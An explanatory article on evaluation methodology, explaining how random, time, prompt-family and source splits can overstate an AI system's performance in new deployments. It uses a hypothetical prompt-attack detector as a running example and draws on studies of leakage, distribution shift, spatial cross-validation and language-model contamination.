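# How evaluation splits by time or prompt family overstate the generalisation of AI systems to new deployment settings

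## What a held-out test measures

A held-out test scores an AI system on data that its developers kept out of training and tuning. Developers use the score to estimate how well the system will do on new cases, and accuracy figures in machine-learning papers usually come from such tests. How reliable the estimate is depends on how the developers chose the held-out data. If the test cases resemble the training cases more closely than future cases will, the score will be too high. This can happen even when developers hold out the most recent data or whole groups of related prompts, because the test data may still come from the same customers, websites and labellers as the training data.

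Developers usually divide the data into three parts. They fit the system to the training data, which for a neural network means adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. They use the tuning data (also called validation or development data) to set options and choose between versions, then score the chosen version on the test data. Tuning and test data have to be separate because a developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the best scorer has partly selected for luck on those items. In cross-validation, a common variant, developers split the data into, say, five parts, train five times, leaving out a different part each time for scoring, and average the five scores.

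If the test items are a random sample from some population of cases and the system never learned from them, its average score on the sample estimates its average score over that population. The estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows. For a measured accuracy *a* on *n* items, the standard error is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), so 95% accuracy on 10,000 items has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. This accounts only for random variation in which items were sampled. If the system is then used on a different population, testing it on another 10,000 items from the old one will not bring the estimate any closer to its accuracy on the new one.

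Researchers long paid little attention to this condition. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers on natural language processing, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount that for decades the only common requirement was that training and test data differ, which researchers typically met by splitting one pool at random. Scores on such splits rose quickly. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks released in 2018, they rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. Over the same period, other researchers kept finding that models with top scores did worse when the genre, the topic or the population of writers changed. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) draw on 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and conclude that the split determines which form of generalisation an evaluation measures, and that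 the right split depends on the evaluation's purpose.

### A detector for a fifth customer

A hypothetical company sells a prompt-attack detector, a classifier that scores how likely each message sent to a customer's AI system is to be an attack. An attack is a request for harmful content, an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules (a jailbreak), or an instruction planted in an e-mail or web page to hijack the model (a prompt injection). The company trains the detector on a year of labelled traffic from four customers: a bank, an online shop, a hospital and a software firm. It now wants to sell the detector to a law firm, from which it has no data. It can split its existing data in four ways.

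- A random split puts one prompt in five, say, into the test set by lot, and keeps only those individual prompts out of training.
- A time split trains on January to September and tests on October to December, which keeps out all traffic after the cut-off, including any attack that first appeared in the autumn.
- A family split puts all prompts with a common origin, such as a template or an attack type, on the same side, so the detector never trains on a variant of a test prompt.
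- A source split holds out every prompt from one customer, for instance the hospital, and so keeps that customer's users, message formats and subject matter out of training.

Leave-one-source-out repeats the source split for each of the four customers in turn.

Under the random, time and family splits, all four customers can appear in both the training and test data. The score then indicates how well the detector will work for the bank, the shop, the hospital and the software firm, which is useful if the company plans to keep serving them. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) writes that a system that will handle new units (patients, loans, hard drives) needs a test on units absent from training, while for predictions about known units, it is enough that the training information was available beforehand. The law firm is a new unit, and only the source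 split tests the detector on a customer absent from training. Even in that split, the training and test data are not fully independent, because the same labellers used the same guide for all four customers' prompts.

Published detectors have the same problem. Fomin (2026) points out in *When Benchmarks Lie* that the developers of TaskTracker, an earlier detector that uses a language model's internal activations, held out types of attack but took their training and test data from the same datasets.

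### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

The detector gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce either, so neither means much alone. Fomin tested a linear probe, a simple classifier on top of a language model's activations, on datasets it was not trained on. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 6.8%. At 0.9, it caught 59.5% with a false-positive rate of 3.7%. In the same study, a detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also raised an alarm on 82.4% of benign prompts.

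AUC sums up a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If legal language raises the score of every message from the law firm, attack or benign, without changing their order, the AUC on the firm's traffic stays the same. But a threshold that gave few false alarms at the bank may then flag much of the firm's normal work. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a case study on pneumonia images, notes that AUC measures ranking across thresholds while a working system operates at one, and that a threshold chosen on one distribution may not transfer to another. Fomin's results support this, since the best threshold varied widely with the held-out dataset. A buyer therefore needs the detection and false-positive rates at the threshold the company will ship.

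### How the fifth customer can differ

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. Here, *x* is a prompt and *y* is its correct label, attack or benign. The law firm's traffic can differ from the training data in three basic ways, each of which harms the system's performance differently.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, *p*(*y* | *x*), does not. The law firm's staff paste in contracts and write in legal jargon, but a message that counts as an attack at the bank would also count as one at the law firm. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that large language models show some resilience to mild shifts of this sort, but that their performance can drop abruptly on a different language or highly specialised jargon. A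 detector's good results at a bank and a shop therefore don't show that it can handle contracts.

In a label shift, the proportions of attacks and benign prompts, *p*(*y*), change, but the prompts within each class look the same as before, so *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Suppose the detector catches 70% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4%. If 1,000 of 10,000 prompts are attacks, it raises 700 true alarms and 360 false ones. If the law firm sees only 10 attacks in 10,000 prompts, it raises 7 true alarms and about 400 false ones. The share of alarms that are real attacks falls from about two thirds to under 2%, even though the AUC, detection rate and false-positive rate are unchanged.

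In a concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, so *p*(*y* | *x*) is different. "Explain how people launder money through property sales" may be a harmful request in the online shop's chat window and a routine question at a firm that defends fraud cases. Hupkes and colleagues instead call this "label shift". Their example is "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If the same message has opposite labels at two customers, no detector given only the message can be right for both. One remedy Hupkes and colleagues describe is to add an indicator of the domain to the input, which here would mean including which customer the message came from.

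Moving to a new customer will often combine the three kinds of shift. Splitting the four customers' data by source can expose the first two, because the customers differ in what their users write and in how often anyone attacks them. The split measures concept shift poorly if one team labelled everything by one rulebook, because the labels were not based on the law firm's own view of what counts as harmful.

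### Leakage and shortcuts

Leakage is the use in training of information that will not be available when the system makes predictions in deployment. The simplest form is a copy of a test item in the training data. Fomin found 10.5% exact duplication across datasets in a benchmark of 18 prompt datasets. All the duplicates were benign prompts, such as stock instructions and email headers. Holding out one dataset does not remove copies of its prompts from the others, so evaluators have to search for duplicates whichever split they use.

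Whether other kinds of overlap count as leakage depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A detector that will be used at the bank in April can fairly be trained on the bank's traffic from March. If the company offers the score as evidence about the law firm, the same overlap is a problem, because the detector will have no past traffic from the law firm to train on.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in a new source. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, uses Geirhos and colleagues' definition of shortcut learning as reliance on decision rules that succeed on benchmark data and fail under distribution shift. Prompt-attack benchmarks encourage shortcut learning. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main comparison, six contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so a classifier can score well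 by learning that text formatted like WildJailbreak, a jailbreak collection, is malicious and text formatted like the Enron e-mails is benign. The company could have the same problem if the bank forwarded only messages its security team had flagged, while the shop sent ordinary traffic. Any quirk of the bank's message format would then predict "attack" on both random and time splits, but not at the law firm.

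A model can score well on a held-out test without using the evidence the task should require, even when the data contains no duplicates and no information from the future. Finding no leakage therefore does not rule this out. One simple check is to train a model on inputs that lack that evidence. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* cites two studies in which models that saw only the second sentence did substantially better than chance. Such results cast doubt on the benchmark before anyone has examined a particular model.

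### Fitted components and pretrained models

We have assumed so far that the evaluator chooses what the system learns from. This holds for a component fitted on the evaluator's own data, such as a detector trained from scratch or the changes fine-tuning makes to an existing model. If the company leaves the hospital out of the training set, that component learns nothing from the hospital's traffic.

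Developers pretrain general language models on vast bodies of text that outsiders usually cannot inspect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of what developers disclose, found companies most opaque about training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the index also added indicators and companies that year. Dhar and colleagues note that without the training corpus, it is hard to establish whether a model has already seen the test material (contamination) and hard to tell memorisation from generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers claim to test generalisation without checking how the test data relate to what the model learned from. They found that the share of such studies rose in the years before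 2022 and suspected that large, closed training corpora were the main reason.

*AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments, has a training set of experiments published before 2021 and a test set of those published after 2021. This split works for a predictor fitted only on the training set, but only partly for a language model, which has probably read much of the later literature. *AssayBench* therefore adds 19 experiments published after September 2025, a small sample that is held out only for models whose training data ended before then.

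*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) calls it challenging to define truly unfamiliar data for heavily pretrained models. To be more certain that the test data is unfamiliar, its experiments begin with a small model trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors, then test it on text with errors inserted. For models of ordinary size, it remains unclear whether the test data is unfamiliar, and a good score does not resolve this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the users' goals or the form of the interaction change.

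Many products combine a fitted component with a pretrained model. Fomin's probe, for example, is fitted to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model from Meta that may have been trained on some of the same public datasets. Leaving a dataset out of the probe's training doesn't rule out that Llama learned from it. The law firm's private messages are much less likely to have been in any model's pretraining data, so a test on public datasets could still slightly overstate how well the detector will work on them.

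The company might also skip training and ask a language model whether each message is an attack. That leaves no training set to split, but someone still has to word the question. Fomin tried four wordings with the same model, and detection of injections hidden in outside content ranged from 11%, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. The wording that detected 93% also flagged 91.1% of the benign e-mails in one dataset. Choosing a wording by its score on the four customers' traffic is a form of fitting, and the company can hold a customer out of that choice as it would in training.

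## Choosing what to hold out for a stated deployment

A held-out test supports a claim about deployment when its cases are new to the system in the same ways that the deployment's cases will be. "The detector will work for the law firm" is too vague to test, so the evaluator should first write down whether the dates, the wording of the prompts, the users, the site (here, the customer) and the tools connected to the AI system will be new there. At the law firm, all five could be new. At the bank next quarter, the dates, some of the wording and a few of the users will be new, but the site and probably the tools will be the same.

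The evaluator then holds out whatever will be new in the deployment. If the users will be new, the evaluator puts all prompts from a given user on one side of the split, and if a tool will be new, the evaluator does the same with all content that arrived through a given tool. Anything the deployment will share with the training data, such as the bank's current staff, can stay on both sides, because removing it from training would make the test harder than the deployment.

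If two things will be new at once in deployment, both should be new in the test. To prepare for a new customer next year, the company could train on three customers' traffic from January to September and test on the fourth customer's traffic from October to December. It would have to discard the fourth customer's earlier traffic and the other three customers' later traffic, which is a good deal of data.

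It is not always obvious which unit to hold out, because units nest. A message belongs to a conversation, a conversation to a user, and a user to a customer. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, faced this choice when they used satellite-tracking data from 43 elk in Alberta to model which habitats the elk use. When they held out random location readings, the model looked outstanding. When they held out whole animals, its performance dropped and varied much more from one test to the next. Performance fell no further when they also made sure that the home ranges of training and test animals did not overlap, which they took as a sign that holding out individual animals was enough. The detector company could likewise hold out messages, then users, then customers, to see where the score stops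 falling. But with only four customers, it would struggle to test whether a new industry or language would lower the score again.

The company should use the same kind of split to choose between versions of the detector. Roberts and colleagues simulated 50 species in which related species resembled each other. Random cross-validation was one of the methods that picked the correct form of model in only 12–18% of runs, and it usually picked one that was too complex. Holding out groups of related species worked better. Dhar and colleagues also cite work in which the ranking of systems changed with the split, so a poor split can lead a developer to ship the wrong detector as well as misjudge how good it is.

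### How far a test can understate error

Suppose a system has error rate e_in on cases from sources that supplied training data, and e_out on cases from sources it has never seen. If a share *p* of all cases comes from unseen sources, the overall error rate is the weighted average of the two:

error = (1 − *p*) × e_in + *p* × e_out = e_in + *p* × (e_out − e_in)

This holds for the test and for the deployment, each with its own value of *p*. Subtracting one from the other gives the amount by which the test understates the deployment error:

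deployment error − test error = (p_deploy − p_test) × (e_out − e_in)

The test is therefore too optimistic when the deployment has a larger share of unseen sources than the test and the system does worse on those sources. If the detector does equally well on every customer, it makes no difference which customers are in the test.

Suppose the software firm became a customer only in October. A time split that trains on January to September then includes none of the firm's prompts in training, and they make up, say, 5% of the test data. If the detector's error is 4% on the customers it trained on and 20% on the software firm, its test error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%. At the law firm, every prompt comes from an unseen source, so the expected error is 20%, more than four times the test result. These rates are invented, but Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out study measured real gaps of this kind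 for prompt-attack detectors.

The table below compares the error for four possible deployments with the error on the time split (4.8%) and on a source split that tests only on unseen customers (20%).

| Deployment | Share from unseen sources | Error in deployment | Time split | Source split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only customers in the training data | 0% | 4.0% | 0.8 points too high | 16.0 points too high |
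| Same mix as the time split's test period | 5% | 4.8% | correct | 15.2 points too high |
| Fast growth, with many new customers | 30% | 8.8% | 4.0 points too low | 11.2 points too high |
| The law firm alone | 100% | 20.0% | 15.2 points too low | correct |

A time split is the right test when the deployment will serve the same sources in roughly the same proportions. If a company only wants to know how well its detector will work for existing customers next quarter, a time split matches that setting almost exactly, and a source split would make a good detector look unusable.

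Different combinations of e_in and e_out can give the same overall score. A test error of 4.8% with 5% of cases from unseen sources fits the rates above, but it also fits a detector with 4.8% error everywhere, or one that is perfect on known customers and wrong 96% of the time on new ones. The company should therefore report the two error rates separately, so that each buyer can apply their own value of *p*. In a test of 10,000 prompts, 500 would come from the software firm, which is enough to estimate a 20% error rate there with a standard error of about 1.8 points, but that estimate would cover only one new customer.

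The calculation assumes that both error rates stay constant over time and that e_out is the same for every unseen source, but neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If attackers change their methods, error will rise even at the bank, and a time split from last autumn will understate it even with no new customers. If the law firm is harder than the software firm and has an error of, say, 30%, the time split understates its error by 25.2 points instead of 15.2. The company will probably also retrain on all four customers before selling to the law firm, which could lower e_out.

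The formula works for any rate that is an average over cases. For the false-positive rate, *p* is the share of benign prompts that come from unseen sources, and for the detection rate it is the share of attacks that do. The formula does not work for AUC, because AUC compares attacks with benign prompts across customers as well as within each one.

### The dispute over blocked cross-validation

Ecologists have argued for years about how strict a split should be. They often measure a quantity such as forest biomass at a limited number of places and use climate and satellite data to predict it elsewhere. Nearby places tend to be alike (spatial autocorrelation), and field measurements often come in clusters, so a random test point usually has a similar training point close by. Blocked cross-validation instead holds out whole regions, periods or groups in turn.

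The choice of what to hold out can change how accurate a map appears. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of soil nematodes with an R² (the share of variation that the model explains) of 0.46 under random cross-validation and 0.19 under spatial cross-validation. For a map of forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the validation method.

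To compare random and blocked splits, Roberts and colleagues simulated 100 landscapes, trained a model on each, and took its average error on the other 99 as the true error. Random splits greatly underestimated this error. Blocked splits came much closer, but the blocks had to be substantially larger than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated. They recommend blocking wherever data have this kind of correlation, but accept that random splits may be fair for a model that will only predict for the same places, times or individuals. They also warn that blocking can remove a whole range of conditions from training. If the only mountains are in the held-out region, the model has to extrapolate to mountains, and the test will overstate its error for a deployment where it has trained on some.

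Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that this pessimism makes spatial cross-validation unsuitable for maps. They treated a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They then drew 500 training locations, fitted a model and compared several estimates of its error, repeating this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing locations. Both spatial methods, one of which excluded all training data within 350 km of each test point, overestimated the error. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training locations were spread across the area, but too optimistic when they were clustered.

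Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted as the true error. Roberts and colleagues scored their models on entirely new landscapes, where p_deploy is 1. Wadoux and colleagues scored theirs on the area that had supplied the training data, where most locations were fairly near a training point if the sample was well spread. Each simulation supports the split that resembles its own target, but not a general rule that stricter splits are better or that random splits are good enough.

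Wadoux and colleagues would prefer to avoid the choice by drawing a probability sample, in which every location in the target area has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Such a sample gives an unbiased estimate for the area even if some test points are close to training points, because some locations in the area are also close to training points. For the detector, this would mean labelling a random sample of the law firm's traffic, which the company can't do until it has access to that traffic.

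In *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, Mila, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to match the split to the prediction task when no such sample exists. The evaluator measures how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point, then builds a test with similar distances. The software function *spatial_nndm_cv* does this by removing training points near the test points until the distances match or only a set minimum share of the training data remains. The result is close to a random split when the training points cover the map well, and closer to a blocked split when the map extends far beyond them.

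Linnenbrink and colleagues tested a later version of this method by extending the Amazon experiment to four cases, ranging from randomly spread training points to a model applied to a separate region. The matched splits gave reliable estimates in every case except the separate region, where both they and the blocked split overestimated accuracy. The held-out regions were evidently still more like the training data than the new region was. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend limiting predictions and the accuracy claim to an "area of applicability", where conditions differ from the training data no more than they did in cross-validation.

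This limit matters for the law firm, which is a "separate region" case. Holding out the hospital may still underestimate the error on law-firm messages if the hospital is more like the bank and the shop than the law firm is. The company could compare unlabelled law-firm messages with its training data and flag those that are further away than any held-out customer's messages were. But this needs a good measure of distance between texts, and it will miss cases where a familiar-looking message has a different correct label at the law firm.

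### An audit of 128 benchmark datasets

To check whether a benchmark's split fits a claim, an evaluator needs to know which person, device or site each item came from, but that information is often missing. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying single time series such as heartbeats or household power use. For each of its 128 datasets, they wrote down the relevant new case, such as a new patient or household, and looked for evidence that the split kept such cases separate between the training and test sets.

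The researchers documented a concern in 41 of the 128 datasets and found too little information to verify separation in another 65, for a total of 106, or 83%. Many of those 65 may be fine, so the total should not be read as a count of faulty splits. Seven datasets did separate the relevant sources, and another seven used different periods of the same continuing process. The remaining eight were synthetic, so the question did not apply in the same way. Language-model agents did much of the drafting and checking, and the researchers decided the cases where agents disagreed or had low confidence, so some individual verdicts could be wrong.

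The verdicts depend on the intended use. Two of the datasets contain gestures by the same four smartwatch wearers. GesturePebbleZ1 has training data from one recording session and test data from another, with all four people in both. GesturePebbleZ2 has two people in the training data and the other two in the test data. Swelam and colleagues list a concern for Z1 because they treat new wearers as the relevant case. Z1 would be the better test for a watch that learns its owner's gestures.

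In other datasets, the task is to identify a known individual, so the same individuals must appear in both the training and test sets, but the test recordings should be new. In one dataset, the task is to identify which of four people produced a heart trace, but the training and test traces very probably come from the same recording of each person. A model could score well by recognising something about the recording, such as how the electrodes were placed, and fail on a recording of the same person made another day.

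Seventeen of the 41 datasets with a concern have exact copies of training items in the test set, and these provide real values for the formula. In Crop, a dataset of satellite measurements, 16.4% of test items are copies. A standard classifier was right on 99.2% of the copies and 72.2% of the other items. If every item in deployment is new and about as hard as those other items, the overall test score is about 4.4 points too high. PowerCons has a larger share of copies, 37.2%, but they add only about 0.3 points because the classifier was right on 99.1% of the other items. In ElectricDevices, the copies lower the score because some have conflicting labels.

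Removing the copies from Crop would not make it a test of new farmland, because all its items are pixels from one scene in one season, and neighbouring pixels may show the same field. The 72.2% could still be too high for a different region or year.

### From claim to split

The table applies the same procedure to the detector. Each row lists a claim the company wants to make, the data it should hold out, and the main question the test would leave unanswered.

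| Deployment claim | What will be new | What to hold out | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will keep working for the current customers next quarter | Dates | All traffic after a cut-off date | New customers |
| It will catch attacks built from templates it has not seen, at current customers | Wording | Whole prompt families | New customers and later changes in normal traffic |
| It will work for new staff at current customers | Users | All prompts from each held-out user | Other customers' formats and subject matter |
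| It will work when a current customer connects a new tool, such as e-mail | Tool | All content that arrived through one tool, repeated for each tool | Tools unlike any in the data |
| It will work for the law firm now | Customer, and with it users, formats and subject matter | All prompts from one customer, repeated for each customer | Whether the law firm is harder than the customers tested |
| It will work for the law firm next year | Customer and dates | One customer's later traffic, with training only on other customers' earlier traffic | Larger changes than the data cover |
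| It will work across a growing business, with a known share of traffic from new customers | A mixture | Later traffic from known customers and all traffic from held-out ones, scored separately and weighted by the expected shares | Errors in the forecast of those shares |
| It will agree with the law firm's own view of what counts as an attack | Labelling rules | No split of the existing data is enough; the firm has to label a sample of its own traffic | Later changes in the firm's rules or traffic |

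## Holding out later data

The company needs a time split to support the claim that the detector will keep working for its four current customers next quarter. Without one, the detector could learn from events that happened after the ones it is tested on, which it couldn't do in use.

### Why time splits replaced random ones

Malware researchers learned early that random splits can be misleading. By 2018, published classifiers for Android malware had F1 scores of up to 0.99. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of malware caught, and its maximum is 1.) In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued that such results were commonly inflated, for two reasons. Researchers ignored dates, so a classifier could train on apps from 2016 and be tested on malware from 2014, which is impossible in real use. The data were also unrepresentative of deployment,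 for instance in their proportion of malware. Pendlebury and colleagues proposed rules to prevent both faults and used them to re-test three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning three years. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even when developers keep retraining them.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal question answering, reports that Lazaridou and colleagues found language models did worse the further the test text lay beyond their training period, and argued for routinely testing on later data. Most early datasets for studying change over time covered a single application, such as drug discovery or tweet hashtags. *Wild-Time* (2022) combined seven datasets from different fields in which the data had changed naturally over the years, and added a procedure for testing models that keep learning as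 new data arrive.

### Making the split

The cut-off should leave a test period that extends as far past the training data as the system will be in use. Hendel shows why with a timing audit, in which a classifier is given two records from the same unit and predicts which came first. For hard-drive records 7 to 29 days apart, its AUC was 0.525, barely above chance. At 90 to 180 days, it was 0.734, so the records had changed noticeably. A test one month ahead would therefore be weak evidence of how a drive model will perform over six months. A company that retrains its detector every quarter should test on a full quarter and report each month separately.

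The company then has to deal with training labels that depend on events after the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is the end of September, and the company labels a prompt as an attack if the customer confirms an incident within 30 days. The label on a prompt from 20 September can then depend on what happened in October. The company should therefore drop every prompt after 31 August from training, a step known as purging.

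A test on later data may also need an embargo, a further gap between the last training item and the first test item. One reason is that some features are calculated from past data. On 2 October, for example, a count of a user's alarms over the past seven days will be based mostly on September traffic. The detector would have this count in deployment, so using it is fair, but it makes the first week of October look more like the training data than later weeks do. Another reason is that detectors are usually released some time after their training data is collected. If labelling and checking take six weeks, the released detector will never process traffic that is only one day newer than its training data, so the test shouldn't include any. A gap doesn't guarantee independence, however. *It's TIME* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, warns that strong dependence over time can leak information even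 between datasets from separate periods.

The company should use only data from before the cut-off to set everything else it fits, including the values it fills in for missing fields, the alarm threshold and any list of known attack phrases. The harm from breaking this rule varies. When Hendel filled gaps in hospital records with averages from the whole dataset instead of the training records, one of his main results changed by at most 0.0002 AUC. But a phrase list compiled in December would contain attacks that are supposed to be new to the detector in October.

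Choosing between versions of a system requires data from a separate period, between the training and test periods. *AssayBench*, the benchmark of gene-perturbation experiments, uses 2021 for this. An automatically optimised prompt raised one language model's score on the 2021 experiments from 0.156 to 0.192, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 an ideal one. This gain did not carry over to the main test set of later experiments, where the same prompt lowered the score slightly, from 0.145 to 0.141. On the 19 experiments published after September 2025, however, the prompt raised the score from 0.091 to 0.140.

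Finally, the company should compare its cut-off date with the pretraining cut-off of any underlying language model. If that model's data run to November, a test on October's public jailbreaks is a time split only for the detector's own fitted parts.

These steps keep later events and labels out of the fitted parts. If the test data were created after pretraining, the steps also rule out memorised test items. But the training and test data still share customers, labellers, tools and many users.

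### The same units on both sides of the cut

Hendel measured how much this sharing can matter in seven public datasets of operational logs, whose units are intensive-care patients, hard drives, mortgages, ships, online students and wind turbines. His identity audit pairs a record either with a later record from the same unit or with a record from another unit at that later time. He then trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of pair and tests it on units left out of training. If nothing in the records identifies the unit, the classifier's AUC should be 0.5.

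The AUC was 1.000 for drives and mortgages and 0.955 for ships. When Hendel took the other unit from the five most similar ones, the AUC was still 0.993 for drives and 0.998 for mortgages, so the classifier was not just telling one type of drive from another. The students' click records were much harder to recognise, with an AUC of 0.660, or 0.542 against similar students. In intensive care, the AUC was 0.879 using only a count of how often staff took each measurement in the past six hours, without the results.

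A time split does little to separate such units. With the cut-off at the 80th percentile of dates, 95% of drives and 75% of loans had records on both sides. To measure how this overlap affects scores, Hendel trained pairs of models to tell units that had an adverse event, such as a drive failure, from those that did not. Both models in a pair were tested on the same records and trained on the same number of examples from each class. One trained only on units outside the test set, while the other also trained on different records from the test units. The table shows how much higher the second model's AUC was, on average over 200 repeats.

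| Units | Random split | Time split | Time split with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | +0.045 | +0.041 | +0.019 |
| Mortgages | +0.061 | +0.043 | +0.032 |
| Ships | +0.019 | +0.014 | +0.013 |

For drives and mortgages, most of the advantage remained under the time split, and the middle 95% of repeats lay above zero for both. The last column shows the results with a longer gap, where the models trained on the first 70% of the period and were tested on the last 10%. The longer gap roughly halved the advantage for drives, and their range then included zero, while the range for mortgages stayed just above zero. For ships, the range included zero with both time splits.

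These figures probably overstate the problem for a carefully purged split. Hendel labelled every record of a failed drive as positive, including records from long before the failure. A failed drive with records after the cut will normally have failed after the cut, so its earlier records carry a label that nobody knew at the time. A model that recognises the drive in the later records can then repeat that label.

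Sharing units can also mislead a developer who is choosing between methods, as the hospital data show. Staff measure blood values and vital signs irregularly, so analysts fill in the hours between measurements. One common method, carrying forward, repeats the last measured value until the next measurement. This makes a patient's hours resemble each other, and it raised the identity AUC from 0.916 to 0.993.

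Hendel measured this effect in a model that predicts whether sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, will begin within 12 hours. When he randomly put about half of each test patient's hours into the training data, carrying values forward gave an AUC of 0.887, against 0.724 for the raw values, a difference of 0.163. When he held out the test patients completely, the AUCs were 0.740 and 0.694, a difference of 0.046. Carrying values forward therefore helps with new patients, but less than a third as much as the first comparison suggests. It also beat a more elaborate method, which estimates missing values by regression, by 0.079 with shared patients, but the two scored almost the same when patients were held out. A second set of 12,000 hospital stays, with death as the outcome, gave a similar pattern (differences of 0.150 with shared patients and 0.068 without), although the two datasets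 have a hospital in common.

### When sharing patients did not raise the score

The sepsis comparison split each patient's hours at random, so the model could train on a patient's later hours and be tested on earlier ones. Hendel repeated the comparison in the order a hospital would receive the data. He cut each test patient's sampled hours at the middle and tested the model on the hours from that point on. The model could train on one of the patient's earlier hours only if the 12-hour outcome for that hour was already known at the cut.

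The advantage from sharing patients disappeared. Adding a patient's own earlier hours to the training data changed the AUC by −0.007 with values carried forward and by −0.004 with raw values, compared with gains of 0.151 and 0.034 under the random split. The result also held within each of the two hospital systems. A time split can therefore give a fair score even when the records identify patients almost perfectly, provided that the labels also respect the time order. This is the right test for a ward that will go on monitoring the same patients, whereas holding out whole patients measures performance on new ones.

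How far this carries over to other data is less clear. Only 805 of the 1,305 test patients had any earlier hours that qualified, and all of those hours were negative, because a patient whose sepsis began before the cut has no later hours left to test. The model was therefore never trained on a positive example from a test patient, whereas the models in the drive experiment were trained on positive examples from test drives. Comparing the two results is tentative because the tasks differ, but both fit a simple account in which recognising a unit, such as a patient or drive, raises the score when the unit's training labels indicate its test labels.

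Recognising a persistent attacker from earlier traffic would fairly count towards an estimate of next quarter's performance at the bank, but it would not help at the law firm.

Hendel's sepsis data also show that, even when a test holds out patients, a model can score almost as well without clinical values as with them. The hour of the stay and the measurement counts alone gave an AUC of 0.761 on new patients, and adding the raw clinical values raised it by only 0.018. The company could run a similar check by training a simple model on the time of each message and its position in the conversation. If that model does nearly as well as the detector, the detector may be learning little from the text.

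### Why a language model's score falls after its cut-off

A large language model's pretraining data end at its knowledge cut-off, and test questions published before that date may be in the data. Many benchmarks therefore include dates, and "live" benchmarks, as *Proof of Time* (2026) describes them, keep collecting new questions. Evaluators also often treat a lower score on questions from after the cut-off as a sign that the model had memorised the earlier ones.

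But newer questions can be harder, or concern events the model has read little about. Correct answers also change. *Asking For An Old Friend* cites a test in which eight models often gave outdated answers to biomedical questions because older literature dominated their training data. Any of these changes can lower a model's score even if it has memorised no test items.

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the FreshBench benchmark and measured how well models predict text from different months, counting everything after a model's release as its future. Performance was roughly flat over time on Wikipedia and got worse on BBC news. GPT-4o, used to classify about 500 items, labelled 98% of the Wikipedia text as being about historical matters and 92% of the BBC text as being about recent ones. A Wikipedia article with a new date can repeat facts that have been in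 print for decades. Attack prompts have the same problem, since a message sent in October may contain a jailbreak that has circulated since March.

FreshBench also tests models on predicting events, such as a president's approval rating on a given day. Most models did worse after their release. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 62% correct to 39% in July and August 2024. But scores did not always fall steadily. The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 45% before its release, fell to 30% in July and August 2023, and rose to 46% in the next two months. Its weights had not changed, so the recovery must have come from easier questions or from chance. Differences in question difficulty, or chance, could also account for part of any fall.

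The wording of the questions matters too. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step problems from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers published after the models' cut-offs. But when models were asked to fill in words removed from the papers' abstracts, scores fell after the cut-off, by 3.5 to 5.3 points on one set of papers and by only 0.7 to 2.3 points on another.

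They also rewrote 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse after their training cut-offs. The same program still solved each rewritten problem, but the models no longer did clearly worse on the later ones. If the later problems had simply been harder, the fall should have remained, unless rewriting changed their difficulty. This suggests that a large part of the fall came from the models recalling the original wording of earlier problems. On multiple-choice questions about current events, however, rewriting only reduced GPT-4o-mini's fall from 7.6 points to 5.0, so recall was probably not the only cause there.

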